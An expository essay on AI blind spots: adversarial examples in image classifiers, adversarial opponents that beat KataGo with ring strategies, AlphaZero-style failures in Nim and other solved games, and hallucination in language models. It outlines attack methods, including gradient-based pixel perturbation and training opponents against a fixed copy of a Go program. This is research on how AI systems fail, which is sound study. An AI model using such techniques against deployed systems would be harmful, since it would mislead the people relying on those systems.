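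The claim about trade-offs matters more for blind spots. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay responding to a different post by Hoel and an article by the writer Kevin Kelly, argues that many human trade-offs come from biology. A larger brain uses more energy and has to fit through the birth canal. Brain cells couldn't be much smaller before random misfiring became a serious problem. Evolution also shaped the brain for finding mates and getting along in groups, which a machine doesn't need to do. Engineers can choose a machine's materials and algorithms to suit its task.

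The essay adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if strength in one ability weakened the rest. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks, because some people may simply have more total capacity to divide. Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, but each of them still has to divide a budget. A machine with fixed memory also has to divide it among tasks, although it may have far more memory than a brain.

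The essay concedes that no mind can solve every problem, and points out that a machine could be dangerous without being able to. It makes a good case that human biology does not set the limits for machines, but Fodor's argument never relied on biology. An AI system also has a structure, set by its design and training, that will make some ideas easier for it to form than others. Human weaknesses are a poor guide to which ideas it will miss.

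## Why image classifiers err so close to cases they get right

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misread a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people barely noticed. A network that had recognised an elephant might then label the altered photograph a clock, with high confidence. These altered images, called adversarial examples, are blind spots because nothing in the network's output marks the answer as doubtful.

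A network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of every pixel. An attacker with a copy of the network calculates how a small change in each number would affect the score for the correct label, shifts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. After each round, the attacker pulls back any number that has moved too far from its original value, commonly more than 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under the strongest available attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy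 of 0%.

### The argument from geometry

One explanation is that in a space with so many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not extremely small. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical image then lies √150,528, or about 388, from the centre. Suppose also that the classifier errs on every image beyond a flat boundary, and that 1% of images lie there. The images' positions measured at right angles to the boundary follow the same bell curve. Its top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the boundary is 2.33 from the centre. Half of all images are at least that close to the boundary, so shifting them by about 0.6% of a typical image's distance from the centre (2.33/388) is enough to reach an error.

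Random changes rarely have this effect because they are spread across every direction. A random change of length 388 moves an image by only about 1 in the direction of the boundary, whereas an attacker can make the whole change in that direction. In three dimensions, a typical point is only 1.7 from the centre, so the same boundary would be further from the centre than most points are.

Reducing the error rate helps less than one might expect. If the classifier errs on one image in a million instead of one in a hundred, the boundary moves out to 4.75, which is still only 1.2% of a typical image's length. In general, if σ is the standard deviation, μ the probability of an error and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, the distance from the centre to the nearest error is

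d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

A flat boundary is also the best case for the classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error region had any other shape but the same probability, the median distance from an image to the nearest error would be no greater.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues checked this formula on real networks by adding random noise to photographs. In one case, noise of length 31 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. For most of the test images they tried, the error found was close to the predicted distance. They concluded that a network can have adversarial examples just because it sometimes errs in noise, even if nothing is strange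 about its boundaries.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found a similar pattern in an artificial problem without noise. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on the inner or outer of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25.

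Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error, and the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. But the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A simpler network that suited the task learned a perfect boundary when trained on an unlimited supply of points, and it had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method and argues that it would make almost no errors on the spheres, even with a modest amount of data.

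The geometry also makes these blind spots hard to identify. In the sphere problem, most of a reasonably accurate classifier's errors lie close to a point it classifies correctly, whether or not anyone searched for them. An adversarial example therefore has no distinguishing feature that a detector could use to recognise tampering.

### Real photographs fill very little of the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that does not require the classifier to make any errors. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each number between 0 and 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an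 image with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Two random points in a cube of 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart. If ε is 10, about 6% of that distance, the amount subtracted is roughly U × 10⁻²⁷⁵. So if the images are spread evenly, nearly all of them are vulnerable, no matter which classifier is used.

The guarantee disappears if U is too large. A class that fills only one part in 10³⁰⁰ of the cube has a U of at least 10³⁰⁰, which is large enough. Restricting just 1,000 of the 150,528 numbers to half their range produces a class that small. Photographs are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

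*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is not sufficient, since two classes might occupy the same small region. But if the classes' regions are also more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap, a robust classifier does exist. It can give each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, so changing an image by less than ε doesn't change its label. The paper cites human vision as evidence that photographs are concentrated enough for good, though imperfect, robustness.

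This is a good answer to the claim that geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable in photographs. But the proof gives no general method for finding the robust classifier, and other theorems show that finding one can be computationally hard.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more dimensions in itself makes images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. It also doubles both the image's length as a vector and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the image is no easier to attack relative to its size. Digits enlarged in this way have 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Yet networks for the photographs were far easier to fool, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. For digits, errors could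 also be moved farther from typical images without lowering the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

A classifier could also avoid the theorem by outputting "I don't know" over most of the cube, where no photograph falls. An attacker could still push a photograph into that region, but the classifier would return "I don't know" instead of a wrong label.

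### Patterns that people do not see

Geometry explains why an image the network gets wrong can be so close to one it gets right, but not what the network is responding to when it errs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it responds to patterns in photographs that people do not recognise, which predict the correct label well but can be reversed by a small change to the pixels. Some critics instead take such errors as proof that the network understands nothing.

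*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes two experiments that support the view that image classifiers rely on patterns people don't notice but that carry real information about what an image shows. In one, researchers altered photographs so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". The new network still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. In the other experiment, researchers removed such patterns from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

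This also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns. It makes the errors look more reasonable, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the work as an example of strange intelligence. But the errors still aren't harmless, because someone who wants a program to recognise dogs needs it to answer "dog" when the picture plainly shows one, however good the hidden evidence for "cat".

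Salvatore and colleagues measured how large a region of images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat, and repeated this many times. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearly all the resulting images still looked like noise, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. Because the cat region extends in almost every direction, it passes close to every photograph, including those of dogs and ships. CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, assigned as large a region to a meaningless string of letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

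Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions tended to be more robust, but even in the most robust ones the images varied in about 250 directions. Salvatore and colleagues infer that robustness requires categories as narrow as people's. They probably overstate the gap between networks and people, because they measure human categories by real photographs alone. A cat photograph with a little noise in any of its 3,072 numbers still looks like a cat, so the human category also extends some way in every direction. Stronger evidence for the gap is that the networks are confident they see a cat in images where no person would see one.

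### How far training against attacks has come

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this could go on CIFAR-10 with the standard limit of 8 steps per number. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million adjustable parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results to a formula. With images of the highest quality, it is

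L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the network's loss (a score that is lower for better performance), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither reduces E. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

Their best network reached 73.71%, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their best network used, so the fitted ceiling extrapolates very far from one dataset and one family of networks. A better training method could also change the curve.

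Progress on this test has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 defended networks from a public league table. Its most robust CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and dates from 2024, as do the newest CIFAR-10 entries in the survey. ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The best of four leading ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 62.3%, with a limit of only 4 steps.

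Defending networks against attack also makes them less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended ones were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Whether a defence is worth using therefore depends partly on how likely an attack is. In software that sorts holiday photos, which is unlikely to be attacked, accuracy may matter more than robustness.

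Scale also helps with milder disturbances, but slowly. Zimmerli (2025, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*) tested 36 networks with random noise, masks, style changes and other alterations that don't require access to the network. Ten times as much training data reduced the alterations' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many parameters reduced it by 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger collections, so the choice of data may matter more than the amount.

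### Altered images that mislead people

In 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reported that people made more mistakes on altered images they saw only briefly. Most researchers had assumed for several years that adversarial examples did not affect people. Some researchers doubted that people and networks had much in common, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks' labels fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Some of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

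In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment that made such guesses less useful. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks more likely to answer "cat". The other had a mirror image of the same alteration, which was equally strong but affected networks much less. With 396 participants and changes of 2 to 16 steps per pixel value, people chose the version that networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was small but consistent, and it grew with the size of the change.

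Changes designed using a robust network can have much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With changes of length 30, about 90% of the answers did not match the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

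These changes are small compared with the distance between two photographs, but a change of length 30 spread evenly over 150,528 numbers alters each by about 20 steps, well above the usual limit of 8. The change had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as it misled a robust network. So people also have blind spots of this kind near ordinary photographs, though further away than the network's.

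Adversarial training does not seem to give networks human categories. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two robust networks labeled differently, for instance one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make them disagree, while the majority answer of other people matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

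The networks' average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one of the two was right, the other was wrong. An individual network could still have scored much higher than the rest, but none of the four did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to create the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some of people's categories, but considerably fewer than people share with one another.

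### When the right answer changes

If a small change can make a horse look like a cat to people, "horse" may no longer be the right answer, but the standard test still counts it as right. To investigate this, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. On average, the three labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling that the formula predicts.

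The match rests on three people who belonged to the research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not them. The individual images are better evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, a 2025 note on a newer defence, likewise reports that when changes within the usual limit fooled the network, they often altered what people saw.

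Part of the 90% ceiling therefore comes from altered images whose labels no longer match what people see, so it does not mean that every classifier will always get a tenth of images wrong. To score 100%, a network would have to answer "horse" when people see a cat, which it could do only by relying on traces of the original image that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to networks' reliance on such patterns.

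Some sensitivity to small changes is correct. If one picture can turn gradually into another with a different label, the right label must change somewhere along the way, and a classifier that is right at every step must change its answer there. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers these correct changes as well as mistakes, which is one reason it can apply even to a perfect classifier. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

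The gap of about 17 points between the network and people on the valid images is harder to excuse. People can still see the right answer in most of these cases, so the images contain enough information, and no theorem shows that a network must miss it. On 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, so a person checking the network's answer would probably have approved it.

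## Blind spots measured in game-playing systems

Board games are a good test for blind spots because their rules settle who has won, whereas people can dispute the right answer for an altered photograph. The best programs also play far better than any human, so a general lack of skill cannot explain their failures. An opponent can make only legal moves, which leaves far fewer ways to attack than an image with 150,528 adjustable numbers does. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that Go is also a contest by nature, so a program shouldn't have to play worse in ordinary games to resist hostile opponents. Some smaller games are solved, which means that a program called a solver can calculate the best move in any position and so expose every mistake, including those that no opponent punishes.

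Most of the programs in these experiments follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to choose which lines of play to examine, and more search per move makes the program stronger. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games.

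### The ring that KataGo doesn't defend

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo. Much like the diagonal opponent, these opponents could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they still had to win with legal moves.

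The first successful opponent that Wang and colleagues trained needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early under the scoring rules that Go programs use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new opponent. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group while it surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring in time and lost all of it.

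Training the ring opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the opponent exploits one specific weakness and does not play better Go. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

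### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting network never lost to the original ring opponent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that opponent against the repaired network, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, and the retrained opponent won up to 92% of its games.

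Searching more positions per move reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a retrained opponent beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it searched 65,536. KataGo's developer also added positions from this attack to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which used a bigger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

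They also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The attacker used 6% as much computing as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 it needs to be superhuman. As KataGo searched more, this attack lost effectiveness faster than the ring attacks did. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, so a lack of information cannot explain the mistake.

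For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the repaired KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier opponent with a modest amount of search. But the final opponent, trained with 26% as much computing as the defended network, won up to 90% of games against it, and still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained opponent used less than 5% as much computing as the defended network and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. All of these attacks used rings that, to a person, look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend.

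The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. In a transformer, every part of the board can influence every other part directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. When it searched 65,536 positions per move, it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring opponent. Even the original opponent, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

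The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks, and defending against any one known opponent took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they recommend looking for faster ways to find them. Their experiments don't rule this out, but they show that a program can learn to beat every attack it was trained against and still lose to a slight variation.

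### What causes the weakness

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in ResTNet, a network that places transformer layers between convolutional ones. An earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes a test in which the networks played the original ring opponent from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. A purely convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games, while ResTNet lost 23.91%.

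The researchers also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about the rings, as one would expect of a blind spot, while ResTNet did about as well as the neutral prediction.

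The 23.91% figure probably makes ResTNet look safer than it is, because nobody retrained the opponent against it, and retraining defeated all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual strategies. But the convolutional network in the ResTNet test also handled rings badly, and it learned only from a million games between strong human players. A simpler explanation for both cases is that rings are rare in ordinary games, so the networks had few examples to learn from. This still doesn't explain why KataGo, after training on so many added examples, failed to learn a general rule that amateurs pick up easily.

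In September 2026, the KataGo project reported that its public training run had moved to transformers. Results so far suggest that the change may help against rings but is unlikely to be enough by itself.

### Nim

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so researchers cannot count all of KataGo's mistakes. They can do this for Nim, a children's game in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

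| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The nim-sum has a 1 in every column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in the others, so here it is 010, or 2. A player should always leave a nim-sum of zero, and the only way to do so here is to take two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5. The opponent's move changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

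Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps (*Impartial Games*, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026). The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. After 500 rounds of training, the network could tell who was winning in about 90% of five-heap positions. Its accuracy was a little over 60% with six heaps and close to 50% with seven, no better than guessing. Its moves with seven heaps were also almost random.

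At the start of the five-heap game, the program gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows.

The five-heap program failed badly with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to reducing it to 1, which loses. The search rated that move as losing, but it also rated the other moves the network favoured as losing, so in effect it treated a won position as lost. Only about nine of more than four million simulated lines of play began with the winning move. Yet at most 2,880 positions can arise from this one, so a program that worked through them all would have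 found the answer almost at once.

Zhou and Riis attribute the trouble with Nim to the difficulty of learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. In Go or chess, part of the board usually gives some clue about who is ahead. In Nim, changing a single heap can reverse the result, so the other heaps give almost no clue. Self-play makes this worse because the network learns from the results of games between players that make mistakes. Those mistakes can label a position with the wrong winner, and even a modest share of wrong labels can prevent a network from learning parity.

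Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table without changing the training procedure, the table chose moves about twice as accurately in the five-heap game but estimated who was winning no better than the network had. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, in which case parity no longer matters and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis tested only a small network of one type and do not claim that no program of this kind could learn Nim.

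### Connect Four and Chomp

The same gap between winning and playing perfectly appears in other solved games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. It defines superhuman play as getting better results than humans or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position.

In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with all the squares below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner and then mirroring every move the opponent makes. No such simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general. Plain AlphaZero played the winning moves in sample games on square boards.

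Kong and colleagues also trained versions that received the solver's best moves as extra examples. They ran 60 complete games for each version and tested it on positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Perfect games | Optimal moves in those games | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
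| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

It is not surprising for a program that plays 78.5% of its moves optimally never to play a perfect game, because the Connect Four games lasted about 36 moves on average. If mistakes were independent, a program would need to play about 98% of its moves optimally to play even half of its games perfectly. Some of the "mistakes" may also have only delayed a win, because the solver scores a quick win above a slow one. However, plain AlphaZero usually made its first mistake within the first two moves, in positions it must have seen thousands of times. The solver's moves delayed the first mistake to about the sixth move.

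One likely reason is that self-play gives the network misleading results to learn from. The solver rated 814 Connect Four positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them because the opponent, the same program, later made a mistake. Training on such games teaches the network to rate bad positions as good.

In the version of Chomp where the trained program played 60 perfect games from the normal start, it still failed in 6 of 35 random positions on the same board. This shows why the difference between a champion and an expert matters. The random samples are small, though, and a perfect score on them doesn't rule out mistakes in complete games. On the 9 × 10 board, the program got all 34 random positions right but made 58 mistakes in its complete games.

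### Faults of a training method

A few lines of code that calculate the nim-sum can play Nim perfectly with any number of heaps. So the blind spots that Zhou and Riis found come from a way of training neural networks, not from bounded intelligence in general. The same reasoning applies to the solved games that Kong and colleagues studied, since the solvers are also finite programs. Zhou and Riis also give a chess example in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, examined more than a million positions and missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional chess program would typically find it almost instantly.

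Go is harder to judge. It has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo must have some weaknesses because no computer can play perfectly. This supports the claim that Go programs will always have some blind spots. But the ring is a poor example of an unavoidable weakness, since amateurs, who are also bounded and play much worse than KataGo, can learn to avoid it in a few minutes.

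The code that plays Nim uses a strategy a mathematician had already found, while AlphaZero had to discover it from the rules. That is a good reason not to call AlphaZero stupid, but it doesn't make the failure inevitable. Zhou and Riis suggest letting a learning program do calculations or call a solver during a game. An AI agent that can write and run code can already do this, though it still has to recognise when a calculation is needed.

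The results still matter for safety because developers build most AI systems by training neural networks and seldom have a solver to check them against. Riis concludes in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) that impressive performance does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. A high win rate in Nim or Go is weak evidence of how the program will play in positions its usual opponents never reach.

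### Errors that a weaker player can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an "efficient" agent helps explain why the ring is surprising. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls an agent efficient relative to an observer in some domain if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If people could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would correct the estimate.

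The same idea applies to choosing actions, where the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. In Arbital's example, an ordinary person who sees a modern chess program make a move that looks bad should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds that people without a machine's help can no longer detect any systematic bias in a chess program towards moves that don't lead to winning.

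KataGo fails this test because an amateur who has learned the ring trick can predict that it will leave the ring undefended and can name a better move. In the comments on Arbital's page, a defender of the idea argues that an AI which isn't efficient in any domain "must not even be able to play superhuman chess". This doesn't hold for Go, where KataGo plays far above human level yet makes an error that much weaker players can predict. Beating all human experts therefore doesn't show that a system has no predictable errors.

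But the result is less damaging to the idea of efficiency. Arbital does not claim that current programs are efficient relative to all of humanity, and it says that even chess programs sometimes make moves that a strong human could improve on. Efficiency also depends on what the observer knows. Before Wang and colleagues trained their opponent, hardly anyone could have predicted the error, and finding it took a great deal of computing. People can exploit the ring today because they learned from the machine that discovered it.

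Another commenter argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The argument assumes that it corrects any bias it knows about and that it predicts its own errors better than people do. If people could predict one of its errors, it would already have predicted and corrected that error. The conclusion follows, but it depends mainly on the second assumption, which KataGo doesn't satisfy because it cannot read about the ring attack or study its own defeats between games. An AI system that could do both might remove every error that people know about, as KataGo's developer largely did for the original ring. The attacks that Tseng and colleagues found afterwards show that such a system could still have undiscovered errors, and once someone finds one, much weaker players may be able to use it.

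## Whether a system can know where it is likely to be wrong

A system that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could ask for help or decline to act, and its blind spots would become known gaps. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text, are a good test of how far this can go because people can check what they write. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. None of the answers contained a warning, but the disagreement among them strongly suggested that the model was guessing.

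### A truth built to defeat the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a diagonal construction to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to every question. They list the models in some class, at every stage of their training, and number the questions. They then choose f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which means every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If f's answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, model 5 gets question 5 and every later question wrong.

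The list cannot include every possible program. The proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this mistake when it has a program list all computable models and then compute a function that differs from each. If every computable function counts as a model, that function is also on the list and would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using only lists that a program can produce, and by treating any other model as a list of one. Their theorem therefore repeats the existence claim that, for every model, there is some truth that the model gets wrong and another program can compute.

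Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak because the proof defines the correct answers based on the model's answers, whereas a person's birthday does not depend on a model's output. They do give some natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters using a two-letter alphabet. With n = 100 the list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and no model could finish it. But it is easy to see that the task is too long, and a model can answer that it is.

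The formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error because it is not the answer f gives. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly does the same, treating silence or refusal as failure when a model is asked for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If refusals don't count as errors, their argument shows only that whenever a model answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make the answer wrong. The same is true of any guess about something unobserved, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. They also accept that the theorem doesn't cover models that can look things up.

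*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, not eliminate it. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument that does not depend on an opponent. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in natural text, much as a calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts of rain come true 30% of the time.

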